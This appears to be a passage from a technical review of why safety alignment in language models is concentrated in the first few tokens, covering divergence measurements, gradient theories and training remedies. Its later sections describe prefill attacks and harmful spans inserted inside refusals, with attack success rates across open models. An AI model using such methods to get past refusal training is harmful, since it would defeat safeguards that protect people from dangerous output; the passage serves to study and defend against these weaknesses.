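| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

With only the first 40% of each response, the reward model scored slightly higher on Skywork than with the full response, and two points lower on UltraFeedback. With only the first quarter, its score fell about six points on Skywork and ten on each of the next two datasets. The researchers included SHP, whose responses were written by people, because the other datasets contain text from language models and the pattern might have come from the way such models write. On SHP, the score with the first quarter fell only three points, which counts against that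 explanation.

The totals combine large gains and large losses. On Skywork, cutting responses to 40% reduced accuracy on chat comparisons from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning comparisons from 70.4% to 81.0%. On RLHFlow, the improvement at 50% came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. These reward models probably learned something misleading about reasoning from the full responses, and cutting the responses removed it, since the second half of a solution very likely contains some information about its quality.

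On Skywork, safety comparisons survived the cuts better than other kinds, with accuracy falling only from 82.2% to 80.3% when a quarter of each response remained. This might be expected, since a reader can recognise most refusals from their first words. On UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, however, accuracy on safety comparisons fell by more than six points.

Two features of the design make the finding weaker than it first appears. "Early" here covers far more than the few tokens Qi and colleagues meant, since 40% of a 500-token response is 200 tokens. The researchers also kept a fixed share of each response, so the longer response in a pair stayed longer after the cut. A reward model could still have used length, which often influences judgements of quality.

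DPO on the shortened data gave similar results. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on the first halves. Training on only the first quarters gave 21.1%, no better than before training. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) keeps the whole response but gives later tokens less weight in the DPO loss, and reports consistent gains over ordinary DPO.

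Qi, Qiu and colleagues then looked at what a trained model does when it writes. They used a Llama 3 model that had been through several rounds of DPO, with its supervised fine-tuned starting point as the reference model. Over 1,000 instructions, the divergence between the two was high at the start and fell as the response went on. In the next test, the DPO model wrote only the first $t$ tokens and the reference model wrote the rest. The comparison was a blend of the two models at every position,

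$$\pi_{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}$$

where $a = 0$ gives the reference model and $a = 1$ the DPO model. A separate reward model scored the responses, and the researchers plotted the scores against the total divergence from the reference model.

At the same divergence from the reference model, using the DPO model for only the opening earned a higher reward than blending the two models throughout. The opening is therefore an efficient place to depart from the reference model. Another method also beat the blend by using the DPO model wherever the next-token divergence exceeded a threshold, early or late, and the reference model everywhere else. So the advantage may come from choosing positions where the models differ, many of which are early. The reference model had also already learned to write like an assistant, so it was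 well suited to continuing a good opening.

The researchers do not recommend aligning models with shortened data. They warn that it may improve benchmark scores while taking a model further from what people value.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reasoning models learn mainly from outcome rewards. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained in this way on mathematics. One used DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits on change. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

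$$\text{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, M_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the average of the two models' next-token distributions at position $t$. The result ranges from zero, when the models agree exactly, to $\log 2$ (about 0.69), when they have no likely token in common. This upper bound prevents a few extreme positions from dominating an average over positions.

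In the trained models' solutions to AIME problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose a little near the end, where a model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions were much less regular, with isolated large changes throughout.

Even at positions that changed a lot, reinforcement learning mostly affected which of the base model's plausible tokens ranked first. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of these first choices had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

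To test whether these few changes explain the gain in accuracy, the researchers had one model write a solution and replaced its token with the other model's wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME, counting only replacements that changed the token.

| Model writing the solution | Source of the replacements | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with replacements |
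|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens between the two models' responses was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy or to undo SimpleRL's gain. On the 2025 AIME, an average of 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model from 5.3% to more than 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. The base model tokens that lowered SimpleRL's accuracy were mostly sensible words that a reader might consider interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

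The researchers also limited the number of replacements, making them from the beginning of the solution until they reached the limit, then letting the main model finish alone. The first few replacements measurably changed accuracy, which kept changing steadily as the limit rose. The contrast with refusal is clearest here, because five words at the start made base models almost as safe as chat models, whereas the DAPO model's advantage in mathematics depended on choices scattered through the whole solution.

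The small counts do understate the trained model's contribution, because the procedure consults both models at every position to decide where to intervene. Choosing the right positions matters a great deal. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which comes from the same team at Alibaba, replacing tokens at random improved accuracy much more slowly. The most efficient rule there used the signed difference

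$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

for the token $y_t$ that the base model had just picked, and replaced the token if $\Delta_t$ was strongly negative. Replacing about 10% of tokens in this way brought the base model up to the trained model's accuracy. Rules based on KL divergence needed more replacements, and rules based on the base model's entropy needed more still.

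The sign helps because divergence measures only how much the two models differ. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability and the trained model gives the first a much higher probability than the second. The divergence is large whichever token the base model produces, but replacing that token is useful only if it is the second.

Not all fine-tuning changes so few positions. When *Sparse but Critical* applied supervised fine-tuning to the same base model, many more positions changed and the divergence was higher throughout the response, though it still rose near the start. Lin and colleagues had found few shifted tokens in models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they counted a token as shifted only if it fell outside the base model's top three. A token can stay first while its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, which would add to the divergence but not to their count.

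### What a small difference late in a response can mean

If a trained model and its base model barely differ at position 200, training may have failed to affect that position, or the base model's predictions there may not have needed to change. The divergence is small in both cases, so interpreting it depends on the text used to measure it.

Suppose a model is partway through a harmful answer and can only continue or break off and refuse. If the base model refuses with probability 0.01 and the chat model with probability 0.02, the KL divergence is about 0.004. If training had raised the chat model's probability to 0.9, the divergence would be about 3.8. A value near zero is a problem here because both models will almost certainly continue the harmful answer, but it is harmless after the words "I apologize, but I cannot", because the base model can already complete a refusal.

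Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that base models gave to each successive token of these responses. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed around one half. That is high for ordinary prose, which can usually continue in several ways.

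The rise occurred in both refusals and harmful answers. It supports the harmless reading for refusals, since later tokens needed little training, but the worrying one for harmful answers. The base model readily continues harmful answers too, so a model that had learned to stop would have to differ from it there. Qi and colleagues found low divergence at late positions in harmful answers, which is good evidence that safety training had not reached those positions. The profiles from Lin and colleagues and from Qi, Qiu and colleagues come from ordinary instructions, where low divergence at late positions is not a sign of failure. For the reasoning results, researchers measured divergence on the trained models' own solutions, so these results can't show what the models would do after text they would not write themselves.

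*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens to which a base model assigns a higher probability than a chat model does, in both harmful and harmless text. In harmful contexts with an adversarial opening, there were 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from about the sixteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The paper interprets the higher counts as preferences of the base model that safety training failed to remove. But these tokens are also less likely under the chat model than under the base model, so a high count could equally reflect more training. The comparison also uses a base model from Llama 3.1 and a chat model from Llama 3.

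Part of the decline with position has little to do with alignment. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many real options a model has at each step. Their branching factor is

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $N$ the number of tokens. A model that always chose evenly among six tokens would have a branching factor of 6. Alignment reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2. Base models also became more predictable as they wrote, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in base and aligned models alike.

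As the options narrow, two models that favour the same continuation have less room to differ, so their divergence would decline somewhat even if training acted equally on every position. Narrowing cannot explain all of the decline, because two models can be confident about different tokens. In another experiment, Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each answer, but whenever it was unsure, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and they were enough to lower the larger model's branching factor. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mainly steers a model onto predictable paths the base model already contains.

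Averaging over many responses can also make late changes look smaller than they are. If every 1,000-token solution had one changed token with a divergence of 0.5, equally likely to be at any position, the average at each position would be 0.0005. Refusals come at nearly the same place in every response, so their effect stands out in an average, but the effect of a decisive step in a proof does not, because the step's position varies.

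The divergence late in harmful text can be raised. Some kinds of training do change late positions, although Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well developers optimise them. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin harmfully and turn to a refusal, the divergence late in harmful answers became much higher. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to use their reasoning for safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses on safety data and very low on general data. This is more useful than a high divergence alone because it suggests that training changed the model's behaviour mainly where it was supposed to.

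*ShallowDefend* (2026) moves the safety decision by having the model first write an assessment of the request and then a token that records the decision. The paper compares the aligned model with an unaligned version that also writes an assessment. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and then gradually disappeared. Both versions differed sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering immediately. A comparison with the base model would therefore mainly show the change in format, so the unaligned version is needed as the reference to locate the safety decision.

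## Why training changes the opening most

### The first-token shortcut

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can rule out a harmful answer by driving the first token's probability to zero, even if every later token's probability is one. Suppose a model begins a particular 100-token harmful answer with probability 0.5 and always finishes it once it has begun. Training can make the answer a thousand times less likely either by lowering only the first token's probability, to 0.0005, or by making each of the 100 tokens about 7% less likely. But if someone else supplies the first token, the model trained the first way finishes the answer every time, while the model trained the second way finishes it about once in a thousand attempts.

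The single large change to the opening also makes many separate later changes unnecessary. Harmful answers to different requests share few late tokens, but a model that opens with "I cannot" avoids nearly all of those answers.

Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training data do nothing to discourage this shortcut. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses that people wrote, and people who mean to refuse almost always do so at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever samples a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises it for what it would do after one.

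This explains why a shallow change is enough to satisfy the training objective, but not why gradient descent would find that change rather than a deeper one.

### Harm information

Young works out where the gradient goes in reinforcement learning that minimises expected harm, with a penalty for leaving the base model. Let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a finished response. Partway through, the outcome may still be open, so Young defines the expected harm given the text so far,

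$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

where the model itself writes the rest. This is the quantity that PPO's value model estimates, with the sign reversed. It starts at $h_0$, the average harm over all responses to the prompt, and ends at $h_T$, the harm of the finished response. Each token changes it by

$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Given the text so far, these changes average zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average over all possible next tokens. It follows that changes at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

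$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t^2\big], \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t = \text{Var}(\text{Harm})$$

Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$. It measures how much the token at that position reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose a model refuses at the first token with probability 0.9. If it does not refuse, the second token decides with even odds whether the response is harmful (1) or harmless (0). Expected harm then starts at 0.05, and the response can go three ways:

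| Response | Probability | Change at first token | Change at second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Does not refuse, turns out harmless | 0.05 | +0.45 | −0.50 |
| Does not refuse, turns out harmful | 0.05 | +0.45 | +0.50 |

The harm information is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225 at the first token and 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 at the second. These sum to the total variance, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. From the third token onwards the harm information is zero.

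The gradient follows from the REINFORCE formula, which multiplies the harm of a response by the gradient of each token's log-probability. Replace the harm with $h_0$ plus the sum of all the changes, and look at the token at position $t$. The changes at earlier positions do not depend on this token, so they act like a baseline and contribute nothing on average. The changes at later positions average zero whichever token the model picks. Only the change at position $t$ itself is left:

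$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position therefore contributes only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. In the example, a small increase in the logit for refusing lowers expected harm by 0.045 times that increase (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1). A small decrease in the logit of the harmful second token lowers it by 0.025 times that decrease (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). At the third token, the choice of token doesn't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero.

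By the zero-gradient theorem, if the first $k$ tokens always determine whether a response is harmful, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. If later tokens still slightly affect whether the response is harmful, the size of the contribution from position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, provided the sensitivity of the token probabilities to the weights is bounded.

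The zero is an average over many responses. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training on a single refusal also changes the probabilities of its late tokens. These changes cancel over many samples, but they add noise to each batch.

The derivation does not favour the start of a response as such. In the example, the second token carries slightly more harm information than the first. *ShallowDefend* provides a useful test, because the changes due to training peaked around a decision that the model states before it replies. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the stated decision is right and whether some reply follows, so the decision determines the reward almost by construction. When the researchers excluded the reply's tokens from the gradient, safety improved and answer quality stayed the same, although over-refusal rose moderately. This fits the theorem,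 which implies that training on those tokens adds little except noise.

### Autoregressive consistency

Supervised fine-tuning has no harm score, and DPO learns from fixed pairs rather than from the model's own samples, so Young's gradient formula does not describe their updates. Lyu and colleagues cover both methods with an argument about confidence. They start from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of response is under way. The strict form of this assumption is that for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

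Confident predictions produce small gradients, because the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, this factor is 0.98. If it later gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the factor is 0.01, and the demonstration teaches almost nothing at that point. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-probability at each late position is smaller than

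$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits.

In DPO, the bound applies to both responses in a pair. The base model also gives high probability to the late tokens of the harmful answer, so training initially does little to make them less likely. The researchers extend the result to many steps by induction. A small gradient leaves the probabilities of late tokens nearly unchanged, so the next gradient is small as well.

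The theorem shows only that late positions do not change. For early positions, Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds wherever the gradient is not suppressed.

### The incomplete-learning explanation

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes the pattern to a training signal that weakens with distance from the start of the response, so training begins to change the whole response but leaves the later part unfinished. One proposed reason is that late tokens depend on a longer context, which supposedly dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention computations. The other is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own.

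The second reason is partly right. The loss at position 200 sends gradients back through the network's internal states at position 1. But the same weights produce the predictions at both positions, so a gradient that passes through an early state does not necessarily change the early prediction more than the late one. The paper defines the size of the gradient at each position as a direct measure of the signal, but its evidence is divergences and token counts from finished models. Those measurements show that late positions changed less, which all of these explanations predict.

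### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The explanations by Young and by Lyu and colleagues overlap. Suppose a model is partway through a harmful answer and has a 0.001 probability of breaking off. Even if breaking off would make the response harmless, the variance of the outcome at this point is only about 0.001, because the model almost always continues. Harm information is therefore low because what the model will write next is nearly certain, which is also why the gradient is low in Lyu and colleagues' argument. A position can also have low harm information because nothing written there could change the outcome.

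The explanations make different predictions when the model is unsure of the next token. At token 200 of a refusal, it might be equally likely to write "help" or "assist". Young's theorem gives this token no gradient, since the response is harmless either way. Lyu and colleagues' bound allows a gradient there, because the model isn't confident. The incomplete-learning explanation predicts a weak signal based only on the token's position.

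Evidence from other tasks counts against position as the main cause. In *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning on mathematics and supervised fine-tuning both made changes throughout the response. If gradients inevitably faded with distance, late changes should have been rare in both cases. Young's explanation fits the reinforcement learning result better, because a mathematical solution can go wrong at almost any step. The late decision in *ShallowDefend* also fits this explanation.

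They also imply different remedies. If learning is merely incomplete, more training on the neglected positions should complete it. Young would instead change the training objective to penalize failure to recover. Lyu and colleagues would train the model to stop producing harmful content wherever in the response it begins.

### Are late tokens nearly certain?

Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities at late positions that averaged around one half, far below the near-certainty their theorem assumes. They describe the result as evidence for a softer version of that assumption. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) likewise judged that language models' outputs are not nearly deterministic except in extreme cases, though they were referring to whole responses.

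At an average probability of one half, the factor $1-p$ also averages one half, which is a modest reduction given how many late tokens a response has. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat that runs to 325 tokens. At that average, the factors for the 320 tokens after the first five would add up to 160, while those for the first five could add up to at most 5. If all these gradients pointed the same way, most of the training signal would come from late in the response.

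Pushes from different training examples need not point the same way, and this may still explain why training changes the opening most. At a given point in a response, the average push that supervised fine-tuning gives to a token's logit is how often the token comes next in the data minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose the base model gives "help" and "assist" a probability of 0.5 each, and the demonstrations use each of them half the time. Every example pushes one word up and the other down, and over many examples the pushes cancel. At the first token, the base model might begin a refusal 5% of the time while the demonstrations always begin with one, which leaves a consistent push of 0.95.

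Training on late tokens may therefore change the model little even when it spreads probability over several options, as long as that spread matches the variety in the data. This seems a more plausible basis for the explanation than the model being nearly certain of each late token. The average probabilities that Lyu and colleagues report can't confirm it, because a base model could give the right words an average probability of one half and still favour different phrasing from the demonstrations.

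### Are the updates small?

The multi-step theorem requires training to move the weights only a short distance in total. Let $S$ be an upper limit on this distance and $\alpha$ a constant that reflects how sensitive the late probabilities are to the weights. The proof then limits the change at any late position to

$$2\alpha S\sqrt{\epsilon} + (\alpha S)^2$$

With $\alpha S = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the next-token probabilities can change by at most 0.03 in overall size. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is closer to the measured probabilities, the limit is 0.15. If $\alpha S$ is also raised to 1, the limit becomes 2.4, which is larger than any possible change. Lyu and colleagues give no measured values for these constants, so it is unclear whether the theorem gives a useful limit for ordinary alignment training.

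The downward push on a harmful token also grows as training lowers the token's probability. At a probability of 0.99, the token gets only a hundredth of the maximum push, but at 0.5 it gets half. A long run of DPO could in principle get past the slow start, unless something else stops the updates first.

### What shared parameters change

In Young's main analysis of the trained model, each position has its own parameters. If $\lambda$ is the weight on harm relative to the penalty for leaving the base model, then for small $\lambda$ the divergence at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$, which is essentially zero beyond the harm horizon. However, a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a weight change that makes refusals more likely at the first token can also alter the predictions at token 200.

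Because all positions share the same weights, training may make late positions diverge from the base model even where they contribute nothing to the gradient. Young argues in an appendix that these changes are incidental and have no bearing on safety, and predicts that a trained model will differ from its base model late in a harmful answer but be no more likely to start refusing.

The proof doesn't establish this prediction. It shows that the change at a late position is uncorrelated with expected harm. Once harm is settled, expected harm is a constant, and a constant is uncorrelated with everything, so the result would hold even if the model had become far more likely to refuse there.

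Some evidence suggests that the late changes matter. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports that the divergence between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B falls from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 later, so the late positions did change. The researchers also exaggerated the difference between the two models. At each step, they lowered the scores of the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. When the response began with four tokens of a compliant answer, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on general benchmarks. Exaggerating the difference should not have helped if it had nothing to do with safety. But four tokens is very near the start, so the experiment is weaker evidence about position 200.

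### Is a shallow model optimal?

Young describes shallow alignment as the optimal solution to the standard objective when the opening determines the harm. If the opening doesn't fully determine it, the optimal model can change more at a later token. The exact optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each complete response by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ and rescales. With the worked example as the base model and $\lambda = 5$, the probability of refusing at the first token rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the probability of the harmful second token falls from 0.5 to 0.007. The second token changes more because harmful and harmless responses diverge there.

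The same formula applies far into a harmful answer. Suppose the base model would break off at that point with probability 0.01, and the score counts a response that breaks off as harmless. With $\lambda = 5$, the optimal model would break off with probability 0.60, although it would rarely get that far into a harmful answer. If the score instead counts the harm as already done, breaking off doesn't raise the score, and the optimal model behaves like the base model.

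So whether the objective favours a shallow model depends on how it scores partial harm followed by a refusal. If recovering still scores better than continuing, a shallow model falls short of the optimum, but only on text that it almost never writes. The shortfall therefore barely affects the training objective, and the gradient that would correct it is small.

### Credit or coverage?

Finer rewards improve credit assignment, which is separate from coverage, the range of partial responses a training method shows the model. A method with perfect credit assignment can still fail to teach recovery if it never shows the model a partial response that it needs to recover from.

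The loss in supervised fine-tuning has one term for each partial response in the data. If every refusal in the data starts at the first token, no term covers what to write after a harmful beginning, and reweighting the existing terms cannot create one. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, some of the refusal behaviour may carry over to responses that begin harmfully, but the loss does not ensure this.

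*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one component to improve coverage and another to improve credit assignment. The first places the beginning of a harmful answer before the refusal that the model has to learn. The second gives more weight to important refusal tokens such as "Sorry", which are identified by how much more probability a DPO-trained model gives them than the reference model does. With ordinary refusals alone, these weights would just strengthen refusals at the start of a response.

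DPO has better coverage, since every rejected harmful answer exposes the model to harmful partial responses. However, a large change at the first token can be enough to make the ordinary loss small, and the gradient on both responses then shrinks, which Zhao and colleagues consider a weakness of DPO for teaching refusals. Because all tokens share the same coefficient, a gap that comes entirely from the first token weakens training at every later token too. Finer credit assignment, such as a loss with separate terms for later segments, could keep the training signal there from shrinking.

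Even then, the model would learn only what not to write. Suppose the next word of a harmful answer has probability 0.9 and training lowers it to 0.1. The other 0.8 has to go to other words, which may begin either a refusal or a paraphrase of the same harmful sentence. The preferred response does not help, because it refuses from the start and so gives no example of stopping partway.

On-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it writes itself, covers the narrowest range of responses once the model reliably refuses. Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 99.9% of harmful requests and breaks off 1% of the harmful answers it begins. In 100,000 responses to such requests, it would begin about 100 harmful answers and recover once. A perfect token-level reward could identify which words made that one recovery, but it could not reinforce recoveries that never happened. Finer rewards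 would be more useful early in training, when the model still often begins harmful answers, because they could directly credit the words that turn an answer into a refusal. With whole-response scores, training has to average out the noise to find them.

Starting the model partway through a harmful answer improves coverage, but it may not be enough for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the reward hardly varies among the model's responses, even if the average reward is low. If the model continues a harmful answer 999 times in 1,000, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of containing a recovery. In all other groups, every response gets the same bad score, which gives GRPO no training signal. A finer reward could help if it distinguished between the failures, for example by scoring hesitant continuations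 above the others.

The gradient of supervised fine-tuning need not vanish here, because the data supply the response that the model fails to produce. In experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two early language models, Razin and colleagues found that a short round of supervised fine-tuning made later reinforcement learning much more effective. On some datasets, models given demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward they achieved with demonstrations for all of them. The experiments used ordinary text tasks rather than refusals, but the obstacle is the same, because reinforcement learning can strengthen recoveries only after the model has begun to produce some.

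## What happens when an answer is started for the model

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with special markers where each turn begins. Normally that text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes everything after it. A prefill is text placed after that marker, which the model continues as if it had written it.

Developers have ordinary reasons for starting a model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as it stood in July 2025, recommended prefills for skipping introductory remarks, enforcing formats such as JSON and XML, and keeping a character consistent in role play. If a program can read only JSON, the developer can supply the opening bracket, and the model is then very likely to continue with data. *Create a Message Batch*, a page in Anthropic's technical reference, describes prefill as a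 way to constrain part of a response.

Anthropic no longer offers prefilling on its newer models. Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview reject any request that ends with a prefilled assistant message, according to *Claude API errors* as it stood in late November 2026. Developers can instead use structured outputs, which constrain the format, or put instructions in the system prompt. Anthropic does not say there whether safety was a reason for the change.

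No provider can impose such a rule on open-weight models, because people who download a model control all the text it reads. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested more than 20 kinds of prefill in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026). They found that prefills worked against all major open-weight models of the time, although some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills.

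Safety researchers use prefills to see what a model would do if its response did not open with a refusal, which ordinary tests seldom show. A prefill test starts with $N$ harmful requests $x_i$, each paired with a harmful answer $h_i$ from another source. The model receives the first $k$ tokens of the answer and writes a continuation $\hat y_i$, which a judge then rates:

$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i \text{ is harmful}\big], \qquad \hat y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i, h_{i,\le k})$$

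ASR is the attack success rate, and $k = 0$ gives the ordinary test. If safety training had changed the model's behaviour throughout the answer, the rate would stay low as $k$ grew.

### Attack success by length of the prefill

Qi and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack success rate was 0% without a prefill, 42.1% after 5 harmful tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. About three quarters of the rise came from the first five tokens, and the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is within the variation between runs. This fits the finding that the chat model diverges from its base model mostly in the first few tokens.

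Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the test to prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Because well-aligned models seldom write long harmful answers, they took the prefills from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. They then measured how often each model refused within the next 50 tokens. On the AdvBench requests, a 25-token prefill cut most models' refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, and longer prefills brought it close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, kept refusing at longer prefills than the others did, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens and between about 0% and 15% after much longer prefills. Anthropic's new restriction prevents outside researchers from repeating this test on its current models through the ordinary interface.

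More recent open models do no better. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tested four of them on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with a trained classifier as the judge:

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 1.0% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
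| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |

The two 2026 models had no failures when they began their own responses, but they were the most vulnerable to both prefills. The prefills differed in content as well as length, since the short one was the same generic opening for every request and the long one contained the first 500 tokens of an actual answer. The long prefill already gives the model much of the harmful content, so part of the increase in failures may come from having more to build on.

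All four models are small, and larger ones may resist a short prefill somewhat better. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that one short prefill reduced refusal to 3% in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only to 24% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Phi-3 models with 3.8 and 14 billion parameters fell to 0% and 15%. Two model families are weak evidence for a trend, and even the larger models usually did not refuse after the prefill.

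### What a keyword count can miss

Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases. Keyword matching has an extra weakness in this test, because a model may break off a harmful answer by changing to a harmless subject, which is then counted as a failure to refuse. A harmful answer can also be miscounted as a refusal if it uses "cannot" in an instruction and that word is on the list.

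A short window can also miss later refusals. If a model has a 0.5% chance of breaking off its answer at each token, it will do so within 50 tokens 22% of the time and within 500 tokens 92% of the time. The 50-token figure is the better guide to whether the model stops promptly, and the 500-token figure is the better guide to whether it stops at all. A refusal rate near zero after 50 tokens doesn't show that the model would have finished the answer.

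The general finding does not depend on keyword matching, since Qi and colleagues and Yang, Zhao and Li used judges that read the continuation. Yang, Zhao and Li also tried a second judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave success rates of about 99% for all four models after 500 tokens. But a continuation that does not refuse may still not give useful help. In Kwon's tests on the smallest Qwen model, 97 of 100 continuations contained no refusal phrase, and an automatic check rated 94% of these as coherent and harmful. A narrower check found procedural content in only about half of the continuations.

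### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

A prefill replaces the opening that safety training changed most. Lyu and colleagues tested whether a response stays safe when that opening is left in place. They cut off a refusal at a random position, added a short span from a harmful answer, and had the model continue. The attack success rate was above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and it generally rose with the length of the span. Even ten-token spans had a large effect.

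They also compared the two positions directly on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with some additional training on ordinary refusals:

| Length of harmful text | At the start of the response | Inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 tokens | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 tokens | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 tokens | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The differences between the columns are smaller than the variation between runs, so the initial refusal gave no measurable protection. This is surprising, because a refusal opening alone had made even base models almost as safe as chat models. Apparently the opening controls what follows only as long as nothing contradicts it.

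Where alignment fails therefore depends on the kind of text already under way, as well as on distance from the start. Suppose two responses have both reached token 150. One has refused throughout, and the other has 140 tokens of refusal followed by ten of harmful text. The next token is equally far from the start in both, but the first response will very likely go on refusing, while the second will often continue with harmful text.

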